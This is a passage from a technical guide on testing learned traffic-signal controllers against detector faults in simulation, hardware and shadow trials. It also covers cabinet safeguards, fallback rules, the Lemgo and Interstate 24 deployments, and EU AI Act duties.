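In the example, the doubtful lane would be empty in about half the vectors. This would lower its average score, so the controller would choose the measured lane. An engineer could also set the signal to switch to fixed-time control when the 20 answers differ too much.

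The spread measures only how much the model's runs differ from one another. On the morning of the road closure, all 20 runs could return about two cars and still be wrong. An engineer can check the model's uncertainty by hiding readings from healthy detectors and counting how often the true value falls inside the model's 90% range, which should be about nine times in ten. The check should include days with roadworks and big events, when the model is most likely to give a narrow range that misses the true value.

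## Testing a controller against detector faults before it is switched on

Before a city lets a learned controller run a junction, testers have to find out whether it would beat the existing signal using the junction's own detectors, in good and bad weather. They do most of this work in a simulator, where they know the true traffic and can make any detector fail. Later stages add a real signal cabinet and then live detector data.

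### Turning measured errors into simulated faults

The tester starts from the junction's own records of missed and false calls for each lane in each kind of weather and light, of broken loops, and of what each electronics unit sends when a loop breaks. The simulated errors have to match the real ones in how often they occur and how long they last.

If a camera misses 10% of cars and the simulator draws a new random number every second, the camera misses a waiting car for five seconds in a row only once in 100,000 times, and actuated control hardly ever strands anyone. But a camera that can't pick out a dark car against the pavement may keep missing it for as long as the car waits. To model this, the simulator should draw once per car, which leaves one lone driver in ten without a call. False calls also need a rate per hour and a duration.

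As in training, the simulator should pick a cause, such as snow, and apply it to every detector it would affect. Suppose each of four cameras works badly 5% of the time. If their faults were independent, all four would work badly at once for about three minutes a year. If snow caused every fault and always affected all four cameras, the total would be 438 hours a year.

Simulating faults at their natural frequency wastes computing time. If a snowstorm takes up 0.5% of hours, 200 simulated hours will contain about one hour of it. It is better to run each fault state many times on its own, and to weight the results afterwards by the share of time pᵢ that each state takes up:

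average travel time = Σ pᵢTᵢ.

The table gives a starting list for one junction.

| Fault state | What the simulator changes |
|---|---|
| No fault | Nothing; this run measures any loss from training with faults |
| One lane stuck at zero | Each lane in turn |
| One lane stuck on | Each lane in turn |
| One camera or detector unit lost | All its lanes, reading zero or sending constant calls, as the equipment would |
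| Data link down | Readings stop, or repeat the last value |
| Dense fog | Measured miss rates, usually higher upstream than at the stop line |
| Rain at night | False calls on every camera, and slower driving |
| Snow | Long runs of false calls, one or more blocked lenses, and much slower driving |
| Rain at night with a broken loop | Both faults together |

A junction with 12 lanes has 12 cases in which one lane's reading is stuck at zero and 66 in which two are, so a tester can run all 78.

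### Running the comparison

1. Freeze the policy. If it keeps learning during the test, it learns from rewards that the faults may have corrupted, and no two runs test the same controller.

2. Test in a different simulator from the one used in training. A policy may depend on quirks of the program it trained in.

3. Run fixed-time, actuated and max-pressure control at the same junction. Tune all three for the same traffic, and limit how long max-pressure control can keep a lane at red. Actuated and max-pressure control must receive the same faulty readings as the policy.

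4. Give every controller the same cars at the same times. Suppose each controller's average travel time varies by 20 seconds (one standard deviation) from run to run. With different traffic for each controller, it takes about 123 runs to measure the difference between two of them to within five seconds. With the same traffic, and a correlation of 0.8 between their results, it takes about 25.

5. Score each run from the cars' true positions. Count the cars that never got through, and record the longest wait in each lane.

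6. Decide in advance what counts as a pass, both for the weighted average and for the worst fault state.

Test scores need to be chosen carefully. Al Rafi and colleagues originally measured fairness mainly by how evenly a controller served the approaches. A gridlocked junction scored well because it served every approach equally badly, so they added waiting time. They also found crash counts useless as a safety measure, because SUMO's cars make an emergency stop instead of colliding. They counted near misses instead, where a car was less than 1.5 seconds from hitting the car in front. This measure leaves out conflicts between crossing or merging cars.

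### How the Sim2Signal benchmark works

Sim2Signal, a benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues, covers part of this procedure on ten simulated road networks. They trained policies in CityFlow and tested them in SUMO, which stood in for real streets. Before adding any faults, they adjusted the simulated vehicles until each policy's average travel time in the two programs agreed to within 0.3 to 19 seconds.

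The networks come from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. The benchmark includes a single junction and a group of three to 16 junctions from each place. Its two learned controllers are DQN, which estimates the Q-value of each phase with a neural network, and PressLight, which is similar but uses pressure, the quantity behind max-pressure control. Each trained for 200 simulated hours on exact readings.

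Of the benchmark's 3,760 runs, 2,240 deal with detector faults. The rest deal with delayed or forbidden phase changes, different driving, and goals that the training reward left out. The detector faults were as follows:

- Noise: a random error centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 3, 5, 10 or 20, added to each reading.
- Failed lanes: each lane had a 5%, 20%, 50% or 70% chance of reading zero for the whole hour.
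- Short detection zones: the controller received only the cars within 100, 50, 20 or 10 metres of the stop line.
- Combinations: four mixtures of all three, the harshest with 10-metre zones, noise of 5 and a 25% chance of failure.

Al Rafi and colleagues based the lower failure rates on a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loops, a quarter of which reported nothing. They treated the higher rates as stress tests. They based zone lengths on detector handbooks, which give a range of roughly 60 metres for cameras and a few metres to about 35 metres for loops.

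### What the faults did

Without faults, both learned controllers beat fixed-time control on all ten networks. The table summarizes the published travel times with faults, before any remedy. Each type of fault has 40 cases (ten networks at four levels of severity). The second column gives the median increase in DQN's average travel time relative to its average travel time in training.

| Fault | DQN: median rise | DQN faster than fixed-time | PressLight faster than fixed-time | Max-pressure faster than fixed-time |
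|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 102 s | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Short zones | 322 s | 14 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Failed lanes | 69 s | 21 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Of the three conditions, short detection zones did the most harm to DQN, although they are the most ordinary. A working stop-line loop can have a 10-metre zone. Short zones are also the easiest condition to prepare for, because the junction's plans give the length of each zone and the policy can train with those lengths from the start.

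Failed lanes did the least harm to DQN at the median but the most to max-pressure control, which may never serve a lane whose detector reads zero. At the three junctions in Cologne, at the lowest failure rate, max-pressure control took 1,257 seconds, fixed-time control took 169 and DQN took 144. A limit on red time would have prevented the worst of this, so the baseline in the procedure above has one.

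The results for a single network could be much worse than the medians. At the Bullhead City junction with the mildest noise, DQN took 369 seconds, fixed-time control 183 and max-pressure control 144. With noise of 10, DQN took 1,448 seconds. PressLight took 128 seconds with the mildest noise and only 146 with the strongest. The junction, traffic and faults were the same, so the result depended on the trained network. A pass for one policy is therefore weak evidence that another would pass, and a tester should repeat all the runs after any retraining.

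A more severe fault did not always do more harm. At the three junctions in Bullhead City, DQN took 1,349 seconds with 100-metre zones, 2,076 with 50-metre zones and 386 with 20-metre zones. Adding noise and failed lanes to short zones sometimes reduced the time. On the 16-junction Tempe network, max-pressure control took 507 seconds with 10-metre zones alone and 120 seconds in the harshest combination. Random noise probably makes a neglected lane look busy occasionally, so it gets some green time. A tester who ran only the harshest combination would miss the more harmful single fault.

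The travel times are more reliable than the benchmark's queue figures, which appear to come from the faulty detector readings. When the detectors on half the lanes at the Bullhead City junction had failed, one version of DQN had a reported average queue of zero, although cars took 735 seconds to get through.

### What the remedies did

Al Rafi and colleagues compared six remedies for detector faults. Domain randomization retrained the policy on varied faults. Reconstruction used an autoencoder to estimate the true readings and passed them to the policy. The other four (LUSR, DARLA, ATC and VAE) compressed the readings into a short code meant to leave out the faults, and the policy learned from that code. Each remedy had at most 300 further simulated hours.

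Reconstruction left the smallest median rise in travel time across both controllers, but no remedy helped in every case. Reconstruction cut DQN's travel time from 2,333 seconds to 127 at the Bullhead City junction with 100-metre zones, but raised it from 248 seconds to 378 at the single Hangzhou junction with 20-metre zones. Domain randomization cut DQN's travel time from 900 seconds to 160 at the Tempe junction with 10-metre zones. At the quiet Ingolstadt junction with 100-metre zones, it raised travel time from 36 seconds to 154, nearly three times as long as under fixed-time control.

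Failed lanes were the hardest fault to handle. In 17 of the 40 cases, DQN did better with no remedy than with any of the six, compared with five cases for noise and one for short zones. At the Tempe junction with a 50% failure rate, DQN took 155 seconds without a remedy and between 233 and 485 seconds with one.

The training faults are a likely reason. Every randomized run had noise, a short zone and a 10–30% chance of failure in each lane, so the policy never trained on clean readings or with most lanes dead. The encoders in the other remedies also trained on randomized readings. The scoring favoured the remedies too, because each one's result is the average of the five checkpoints (saved versions) that did best in the test simulator, and a city can't try out dozens of versions on its streets to find the best ones.

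The remedies helped most on congested networks, where faults usually did the most damage. On the least congested network, there was little lost performance to recover, and several remedies made performance worse. An agency should therefore test the controller both with and without a remedy.

### A break-even for the Tempe junction

The table gives average travel time in seconds at the single Tempe junction with failed lanes. Fixed-time control takes 198 seconds throughout.

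| Controller | 5% failure rate | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 154 | 154 | 155 | 370 |
| PressLight | 172 | 169 | 236 | 425 |
| Max-pressure | 273 | 269 | 401 | 504 |

Suppose the junction is always in one of two states. In the good state few lanes have failed, and DQN takes 154 seconds. In the bad state the failure rate is 70%, and it takes 370. If the bad state fills a share x of the time and the signal has no fallback, DQN and fixed-time control are equal when

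154(1 − x) + 370x = 198,

which gives x = 44/216, or about 20%. Above that share, the city would do better with the fixed plan. For PressLight, the same calculation gives about 10%.

Broken loops alone would rarely put a junction in the bad state for a fifth of the year, because most agencies have far fewer than 70% of their detectors out of order. A single camera system covering every approach could, if snow or a failed link disabled it for weeks.

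The 20% break-even share assumes that every hour carries the same number of cars. If the bad hours carry twice as many, the share falls to about 11%. It also depends on the benchmark's fixed-time plan, which gives every phase 30 seconds whatever the traffic. If a properly calculated plan took 180 seconds instead of 198, the share would be about 12%. The average doesn't capture the worst waits. At the 70% rate, DQN also let about 220 fewer cars through in the hour than at the lower rates.

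### Limits of the benchmark

Every published result uses one random seed, a number that fixes all the chance events in a run. At four of the five single junctions, the two learned controllers and max-pressure control each had the same travel time at the 5% and 20% failure rates, almost certainly because the same lanes failed at both rates, which would make them one test. Which lane fails can matter more than how many do. On the three-junction Cologne network, travel time under DQN was 144 seconds at the 5% rate and 82 seconds at the 20% rate. Testing the failure of each lane in turn, as in the procedure above, removes this element of luck.

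The benchmark represents every detector failure as a reading of zero. It doesn't include detectors that are stuck on, or cameras that miss a steady share of cars or report reflections as cars. Detectors in different lanes fail independently, so the benchmark doesn't simulate events like a storm that affects every camera. It includes only vehicles, so a policy could score well by keeping pedestrians waiting, and it has no actuated control, the baseline that matters most to many agencies.

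SUMO also doesn't fully reproduce real traffic. Its drivers follow the same kind of rules as those in CityFlow, whereas real drivers park in detection zones, turn without signalling and get distracted. The benchmark can expose a controller's weaknesses, but a controller that passes may still fail on a real street.

### Rain and snow also change how people drive

The benchmark has a separate test, with accurate detectors, in which drivers behave as they might in bad weather.

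| Driving setting | Normal | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap between cars | 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Time gap to the car ahead | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Acceleration | 2.6 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| Ordinary braking | 4.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Delay before pulling away | 0 s | 0.25 s | 0.5 s |

At the Tempe junction, rain did little harm to DQN, which took 167 seconds, compared with 151 in normal driving. Fixed-time control took 210 seconds in the rain. In snow, DQN took 1,179 seconds, while fixed-time control took 221 and max-pressure control 307.

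Slow starts probably explain part of this. At 0.5 m/s², a car covers only 25 metres in its first ten seconds (½ × 0.5 × 10²), whereas at the normal acceleration it could cover about 99 metres. Even if every driver started at once, a ten-second green on snow would let about four queuing cars over the stop line. DQN decides every ten seconds and had learned in a simulator where queues clear quickly, so greens that worked there would be far too short on snow.

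If snow took up more than about 5% of the year, the time lost in it would cancel out DQN's gains over fixed-time control in normal driving. An acceleration of 0.5 m/s² is probably slow even for packed snow, so this is close to a worst case. Retraining DQN with driving settings estimated from simulated trips in the snow cut its time to 214 seconds, slightly better than fixed-time control. Retraining with domain randomization, which needed no trips in the snow, cut it to 244 seconds.

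A tester should run these driving settings together with the same weather's detector errors, which the benchmark keeps separate.

Other recent robustness tests leave out the detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* varies the amount of traffic and where it goes, and assumes connected vehicles or video supply a vehicle count for every lane. Its learned controller had 11–32% less delay than optimized actuated control, depending on the movement.

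*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* includes sensor failures in its definition of robustness, but its experiments simulate incidents that block lanes, and drivers may respond by slowing down, changing lanes or taking another route. Training with incidents did not improve a controller's performance during incidents unless the controller had explicit information about them. Similarly, training with faults often didn't help with failed lanes in Sim2Signal, so a controller trained on a problem still needs to be tested on it.

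### Hardware-in-the-loop testing

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the signal controller is the real device from a roadside cabinet, and only the traffic is simulated. The loop works as follows:

1. The simulator moves the cars and works out which detectors they are on.
2. An interface turns this into the electrical or network signals that the controller would get from real detectors.
3. The policy reads the data through the same software that it would use on the street, and requests a phase.
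4. The controller checks the request against its timing rules and changes its lights.
5. The interface sends the new lights back to the simulator, and the simulated drivers respond.

This stage can reveal problems that a pure simulation misses, because a simulated signal usually changes at once and carries out every request. Al Rafi and colleagues simulated delayed and refused requests. When each request took effect 20 seconds late, as it might at a signal with a countdown display, DQN's average travel time at the Tempe junction rose from 151 to 516 seconds. Under one version of American rules about which phase may follow which, it reached 1,007 seconds. In that run, the policy requested a forbidden phase 255 times in an hour, and each time the signal kept the current phase.

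Both problems had good remedies. Policies that predicted what the traffic would be when their choice took effect cut the time with the 20-second delay to 167–175 seconds. Retraining the policy and then restricting it to the permitted phases cut the time in the second case to 160–162 seconds. Of all the mismatches in the benchmark, delay did the most damage at the median, so it is worth measuring the real delay before training.

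The tester can also create physical faults by pulling out a detector card, cutting the power to one unit, or freezing a video feed. These tests show what value the policy receives in each case and how long it takes to arrive. Both often depend on cabinet wiring and software settings that the simulator leaves out. *MDRC*'s nine-hour run tested a similar chain of equipment with live radar data.

A real controller runs in real time, so a simulated hour takes an hour. With 12 lanes, hour-long tests of each lane's detector stuck at zero and then stuck on take a full day for one controller and one traffic pattern. Pure simulation should therefore cover the full list of faults, and hardware tests only those that depend on the equipment. Testing the complete system also makes it hard to tell which part caused a poor result, a criticism Al Rafi and colleagues make of work that tests everything together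 at one site.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the policy receives live data from the junction's detectors and chooses phases, but the existing controller still controls the lights. The software logs every reading, every choice and how long each choice took. Drivers aren't affected, so the policy can run through storms and equipment failures that would make a live trial too risky.

The tester can use the log to check how often the readings fall outside the range in the training simulator and to test the effect of detector errors. A person uses video to correct the counts for a sample of decisions, and the tester runs the frozen policy on both the raw and the corrected readings. The share of decisions that differ is a measure of how much the errors matter, and the tester can calculate it separately for each lane and each kind of weather. A changed decision does little harm if the two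 queues were about equal, so the tester can estimate the harm by simulating both choices from the recorded queues.

Repeated choices of the same phase can inflate the count of disagreements with the existing controller. Because the signal never carries out the policy's choices, the policy may choose the same phase at every step until the existing controller happens to choose it too. A minute of these repeated choices, one every ten seconds, should count as one disagreement, not six.

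Shadow running can't measure the policy's travel times, because the queues in the log result from the existing controller's decisions. Suppose actuated control serves a side street every two minutes, so the queue there never exceeds three cars. The log then doesn't show how the policy would handle a queue of 15, even if the policy's own choices would soon produce one. For the same reason, shadow running can miss errors that build up over several cycles, such as a drifting queue estimate that ends greens too early.

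The trial has to last long enough to include the faults of interest. If a fault occurs at random about once every 20 days, a four-week trial has a 25% chance of missing it, and a 60-day trial has a 5% chance. Fog and snow are seasonal, so a trial that runs from May to August may include neither. If the log contains a combination of readings that the simulated faults left out, the tester should add it to the simulated faults and run the comparison again.

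## Keeping the junction safe when detection fails

Most detector errors delay people without endangering them. If a camera misses five of 12 waiting cars, the wrong road gets the green and some drivers wait longer. An error becomes dangerous when it leads someone to enter the junction at the wrong moment. The signal equipment prevents the worst of these cases regardless of what the policy requests. The rest depend on how long people wait and when each green ends, and the policy controls both.

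### What the signal cabinet enforces

A learned policy chooses a phase from a list that engineers write in advance and sends its number to the signal controller, which switches the lamps. Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, list eight phases for a junction in Lemgo, Germany. One is red for everybody, and the policy can choose any of the other seven. No phase gives green to two streams of traffic that cross at right angles, but some allow partial conflicts. For example, drivers may turn across a crossing while pedestrians have green, so the pedestrians rely on the drivers giving way.

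A separate device guards against faults in the controller itself. American engineers call it a conflict monitor, or a malfunction management unit in newer cabinets. It works as follows:

1. An engineer programs it with the movements that may have green together.
2. The monitor measures the voltage on each lamp circuit.
3. If two movements that aren't on the list have green at once for about half a second, it disconnects the controller from the lamps and sets the signals flashing.
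4. The signals keep flashing until a technician resets the monitor.

The monitor doesn't use vehicle detectors, so their faults can't affect it. It also can't react when a side street never gets a green, because a long red doesn't break any of its rules.

The yellow and all-red times are outside the policy's control too. Engineers usually calculate them from

yellow = t + v/(2a)

all-red = (w + l)/v,

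where t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed, a a comfortable rate of braking, w the width of the junction and l the length of a car. With t = 1 second, a = 3 m/s² and a speed of 50 km/h, the yellow is 3.3 seconds. A 20-metre junction and a 6-metre car give an all-red of 1.9 seconds. In that yellow, a car covers exactly the distance it needs to stop, so a driver at the design speed can always either stop or reach the line before the red.

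### What stays dangerous

If a lane's detector reads zero, drivers there may wait for many minutes, and eventually some will run the red light. The Federal Highway Administration says there is "little question" that detector faults increase accidents as well as delay, but its maintenance chapter gives no crash figures. Several American states let motorcyclists go through a red light that fails to change, provided they stop and wait first, which suggests that the problem is common. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Lemgo-based Fraunhofer project KI4PED makes it onto UNESCO's list of best practices* reports that long reds often lead some pedestrians to cross anyway. None of these sources gives the probability that someone who has waited three minutes will go through the red, which an engineer would need to estimate the number of crashes.

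A missed detection can lead a controller to end a green while a car is close to the stop line. On fast roads, controllers use advance detectors to avoid ending a green when a car is roughly 2.5 to 5.5 seconds from the line, where some drivers stop and others keep going. If one driver brakes and the next doesn't, the second can hit the first. At 600 cars an hour in one lane, that three-second stretch holds half a car on average. Suppose the controller ends the green when it detects no cars there, but fog makes the camera miss 40% of cars. The stretch would still hold an average of 0.2 unseen cars, so about 18% of greens (1 − e^−0.2) would end with at least one car in it.

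The fixed yellow protects these drivers only if they keep to the assumed speed and can brake normally. On an 80 km/h road, the formula gives a yellow of 4.7 seconds. A driver at 100 km/h needs about 156 metres to stop but covers only 131 during the yellow, so there is a 25-metre stretch where the driver can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before red. Snow has a similar effect at lower speeds. If comfortable braking falls to 2 m/s², a driver at 50 km/h needs 62 metres to stop and covers 46 during the yellow. The weather that hides cars from the camera also makes it harder for them to stop. These figures come from calculations, not crash records, and the Rantoul fog tests can't show what drivers would have done because the cameras controlled no signals.

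If the detectors miss a pedestrian, that person gets no walk signal and may cross alongside the moving traffic. With a minimum green of five seconds, three of yellow and two of all-red, the pedestrian has ten seconds before cross traffic gets a green, but walking across a 14-metre road at 1.2 m/s takes nearly 12. A cyclist starting from rest needs about nine seconds to cross a 25-metre junction, which leaves about one second to spare. Motorcyclists clear the junction quickly, but they may never get a green if the loop misses them.

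Tests of learned controllers, such as Sim2Signal, seldom include these people. In *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, a talk on the Lemgo project, Müller (2024) reports that the camera software there recognized four classes: cars, trucks, buses and two-wheelers.

### Limits on what the policy may choose

The simplest safeguards are limits that depend only on the clock, which work even when every detector has failed. Chen and colleagues argue that agencies won't trust learned controllers without assurances of this kind.

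Where pedestrians cross with the traffic, the minimum green has to be long enough for the slowest pedestrians, which may mean 15 seconds instead of five. A maximum green stops one lane from holding the signal because it is busy or its detector is stuck on. Each phase also needs a maximum red, because a policy could otherwise alternate between two phases forever and never serve a third.

The software has to act before a red reaches its limit, because the current phase must first complete its minimum green and the change to the next phase. Suppose nobody should wait more than 120 seconds, but the software waits until 120 seconds to force a phase. If another phase has just turned green, with a 12-second minimum and a five-second change, the waiting drivers get their green after 137 seconds. The software should therefore act at 103 seconds and, when several phases are overdue, start with the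 one that has waited longest. Minimum greens, yellows and all-reds must always take priority over the limit on red.

Engineers can enforce such limits by removing forbidden actions before the policy chooses, which researchers call action masking. Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, drew the Lemgo phases as a graph, with an arrow for each permitted change. A function labels each arrow 1 or 0 from the sequence of past phases and how long each has lasted. For example, the phase that includes pedestrians can't end before ten seconds. The mask m(a) is then 1 for every phase the signal may move to and 0 for the rest, and the policy's probabilities become

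π′(a|s) = m(a) π(a|s) / Σ m(b) π(b|s), with the sum over all phases b.

If the policy gives three phases probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask blocks the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

The alternative to masking is to let the policy request anything, then block requests that aren't allowed. In the Sim2Signal tests, this left a signal stuck on one phase while the policy repeated a forbidden request. In the Lemgo simulation, masking led to faster training and a better controller than blocking requests in a separate layer.

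Müller and Sabatelli also masked signal changes that were safe but would irritate drivers. The policy sometimes ended the east–west green, held all traffic at red for over six seconds, and then gave the green back to east–west because more cars had arrived. Forbidding this made training even steadier but the controller slightly worse. They concluded that masking made a separate safety layer unnecessary, but an agency should still keep one, because a software error in the mask would otherwise reach the signals unchecked.

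### Recall and its price

Limits on red prevent the longest waits but don't give a lane with a dead detector the green time its traffic needs. Recall does more by serving the phase in every cycle, even without a call. Under minimum recall the phase gets at least its minimum green, and under maximum recall it runs to its maximum green.

According to the Federal Highway Administration, the most common temporary response to a loop that has stopped sending calls is maximum recall, which can raise delay at the junction by 50% or more. A detector that is stuck on has the same effect.

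The added delay is greatest when traffic is light. Suppose a side street needs eight seconds of green per cycle, each change of phase takes five seconds, and the main road gets 42 seconds of green. The main road carries 1,800 cars an hour over four lanes, a quarter of what those lanes could carry if the light stayed green. Main-road drivers are then delayed by an average of R²/(2C(1 − 0.25)), where R is the length of the main road's red and C is the length of the cycle.

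| Side-street green | Main-road red | Average delay per main-road driver |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds, as needed | 18 s | 3.6 s |
| 14 seconds in every cycle | 24 s | 5.8 s |
| 30 seconds (maximum recall) | 40 s | 13.0 s |

The middle row is a compromise based on past counts. If about four cars arrive at random each cycle, 14 seconds of green clears the side street in roughly nine cycles out of ten. At the peak, when the phase would run close to its maximum anyway, maximum recall wastes little green time. An engineer can therefore set a recall time for each hour of the day before any detector fails.

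Recall doesn't remove the danger of ending a green in front of an unseen car. The green ends after a set time, so on a road with 600 cars an hour in each lane, about 39% of greens (1 − e^−0.5) end with a car in the stretch where drivers disagree about whether to stop.

### Falling back to simpler control

If one detector fails, the policy can usually keep choosing the other phases. As more fail, the agency needs rules for switching the policy off. The table gives a starting point for these rules.

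| Fault | Response |
|---|---|
| One lane's detector | Recall on its phase; the policy continues with an estimated reading |
| A pedestrian push button | A walk signal in every cycle |
| Counts wrong but calls sound, as with merged cars on a long loop | Actuated control |
| One camera covering a whole approach | Recall on its phases if the policy passed its tests in that state; otherwise fixed-time control |
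| Most cameras, as in snow or dense fog | Fixed-time plan for the hour, with longer greens on snow |
| Policy computer or data link silent | Finish the current phase within its limits, then actuated control |
| Conflicting greens | Flashing signals, set by the conflict monitor |

Actuated control is a good fallback only if its own detectors work. If a fog alarm makes every camera send constant calls, actuated control runs every phase to its maximum green time, which amounts to a fixed-time plan that nobody has matched to the traffic.

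The fallback plan must be stored in the cabinet so that it stays available if the network connection fails. Software there should also track the time since the policy's last decision and trigger the fallback only after several decisions in a row are missing. In the hardware test of *MDRC*, a decision was missing about every eight minutes on average, so if a single missing decision triggered the fallback, the signal would switch between the policy and the fallback plan all day. When one decision is missing, holding the current phase for a second does no harm as long as the maximum green still applies.

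Every recall or fallback should also send a maintenance request with the detector's number, the time and the check that flagged it. A signal on recall appears to work, so drivers may not report the fault. The old New York figures implied that a broken loop stayed broken for about eight months, which would mean extra delay for all that time.

### When to switch back

In the break-even calculation for the Tempe junction, switching back is worthwhile only if the chance that the detectors are still faulty is below about 20%.

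A repair visit alone doesn't bring the chance that low, since most of the long-dead Californian loops that crews claimed to have fixed then worked for less than two days. A short run of good data isn't enough either. Suppose a loop with a broken wire works for two hours on average before the ends separate again. It has a 78% chance of getting through half an hour without a fault, and a 5% chance of getting through six hours. After a loop fault, the signal should wait for about a day of plausible readings before using the loop again, preferably including a cold night or some rain, since moisture and temperature trigger many of these faults.

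A camera affected by weather needs a different rule, because it can work normally soon after the fog lifts. Half an hour of good contrast in every zone, with counts that match those from another type of sensor, may be enough to start using the camera again, though a blocked lens needs cleaning first.

Switching too readily between the learned policy and the fallback plan also disrupts traffic. Where neighbouring signals are coordinated, each switch puts them out of step for several cycles. If each switch disrupts traffic for five minutes and an intermittent fault causes one every 20 minutes, traffic is disrupted a quarter of the time. Queue estimates and the policy's memory may also be out of date after time in fallback, so the software should reset them. The threshold for returning to the learned policy should be stricter than the threshold for leaving it, and the signal should switch only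 at the end of a phase, after the full yellow and all-red. After a third fallback in one day, the signal should stay in fallback until a person has checked it.

### The Lemgo junction

Müller and Sabatelli modelled the same Lemgo junction for their tests of domain randomization. In the 2021 design, the policy sends a requested phase once a second to a signal logic unit that traffic engineers programmed. If the request would cut short the pedestrians' minimum green, the unit ignores it and keeps the current phase. Müller and colleagues judged that the junction's existing sensors couldn't supply the policy's inputs, which included queue lengths, speeds and waiting times, so the project added cameras and radar.

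The project ended in August 2022 after 30 months. It equipped only one junction instead of the planned ten because of the work involved, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022). The institute called this the world's first use of reinforcement learning at a real junction, although Vivacity's system was already running signals in Salford in 2020.

On the street, the learned controller cut travel times by about 10% on average compared with conventional control. According to Müller's talk, this figure comes from nine comparisons of one to several hours each, in medium and heavy traffic. The travel times came from the same cameras that fed the controller, which is a weakness because any car the cameras missed was also left out of the results. The team checked the travel times against Google's data from phones in vehicles, covering 300 metres of each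 approach, and again found a reduction.

The talk also shows that the system was tested in a narrow range of conditions. The team trained its image-recognition software on about 6,400 pictures from the junction, taken in varied weather but only by day. The wireless link from the sensors to the cabinet dropped out at 60 GHz, and the team found 5 GHz more stable.

Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Whitepaper KI4LSA* (2023) concludes that any controller used this way must keep its safety logic separate from the choice of phase, but it contains no procedure for a failed camera. The institute's follow-up, *Project KISLEK*, covered several linked junctions in Bremerhaven, but only in simulation.

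### Speed limits on Interstate 24

The fullest public record of a learned traffic controller with safeguards comes from a motorway. Since 8 March 2024, reinforcement learning has set the variable speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Each of 67 overhead gantries shows 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph and can change every 30 seconds. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment…*, describe four rules that limit the policy:

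| Rule | Uses sensor data? |
|---|---|
| Limits may fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next (action masking) | No |
| The posted limit must stay close to the measured speed | Yes |
| No limit may exceed the legal maximum for that stretch | No |
| No single gantry may show a higher limit than both its neighbours | No |

The traffic centre's software then checks the limits again before posting them. The speed-matching rule depends on accurate radar readings. If the policy chose 70 mph in a jam and the radar wrongly reported 62 mph, the rule would round 62 up to the next ten and post 70.

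On the gantries with a 70 mph maximum, the rules left the policy's choice unchanged about 98% of the time. This fell to 86.5% in the eastbound rush hour, so the rules changed the policy's choice most often when traffic was heaviest. These figures understate the rules' influence, because they count choices that the mask had already limited as unchanged.

The software fills in missing sensor values by interpolation before the policy runs. Zhang and colleagues don't describe the method or how long a gap it can fill. Interpolation suits a motorway with a radar about every 0.3 miles, because the same traffic passes each radar in turn. If the radars on either side of a missing reading show 60 and 30 mph, an estimate of 45 mph may misplace the end of the queue, but not by much. At a junction, the next lane may serve a different movement, so its queue can be a poor guide to the missing value. The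 software also averages speeds over 90 seconds to reduce noise, which would be too slow for a signal, where a queue can appear and clear within that time.

With radar data, the learned policy showed the 30 mph warning on the gantry before a slow stretch 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the older rule-based controller. Recalculating the policy's choices with better readings from a dense camera system raised this to 94.0%. Scoring the policy against the radar data it had used as input gave 98.0%, which was far too high. A city should likewise score a learned signal with sensors that the policy doesn't use.

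Zhang and colleagues also report that the crash rate fell by 26%. Their table shows a 14% fall at times when the system showed reduced speed limits, or would have shown them before it existed, and a 12% rise at other times, so the 26% appears to be the two figures added together. The data combine results from the learned controller and the earlier rule-based one, so they don't show that learning made the road safer.

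The preparation is worth copying. The policy first ran on live data without controlling the road. Each new version spends about a month in testing, then must pass a checklist while connected to the traffic centre's software. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, also compared real readings with simulated ones using the Wasserstein distance. For two equally long sorted lists of one quantity, this is the average gap between matching entries. If three simulated speeds are 30, 40 and 50 mph and the real ones are 32, 45 and 58, the distance is (2 + 5 + 8)/3 = 5 mph. Real days differed more from the simulation than from each other, but the policy still ran with few interventions.

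### What the law requires

Salzburg Research's *Factsheet 1d KI Verkehrsmanagement* notes that the EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure. The Act's list of such infrastructure includes road traffic. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people. An agency could argue that a policy limited to safe phases is not a safety component, because the conflict monitor and the timing limits provide the safety. The long reds and badly timed greens described above weaken that argument, so an agency should get legal advice before relying on it.

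Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which can include having backup and fail-safe plans. A detector failure is one such fault. Systems that keep learning in use must also limit the risk that biased outputs corrupt their later inputs, which matters for a controller that calculates its reward from faulty detectors. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for this group of systems, so a buyer needs to check the date in the current text.

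American and British rules mostly govern what the signal shows, regardless of how the controller chose it. The American *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* recommends a yellow of three to six seconds and doesn't allow its length to vary from cycle to cycle within one timing plan. British signals use a fixed three-second amber. A learned policy can meet these rules by letting the ordinary controller time the change from green to red.

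Getting AI-controlled signals approved may be harder than making them compliant. The Lemgo white paper found that city administrations and many approving authorities weren't ready to assess these signals. The cities consulted for it wanted Germany's signal guidelines to cover AI control.

### Deciding whether to switch the controller on

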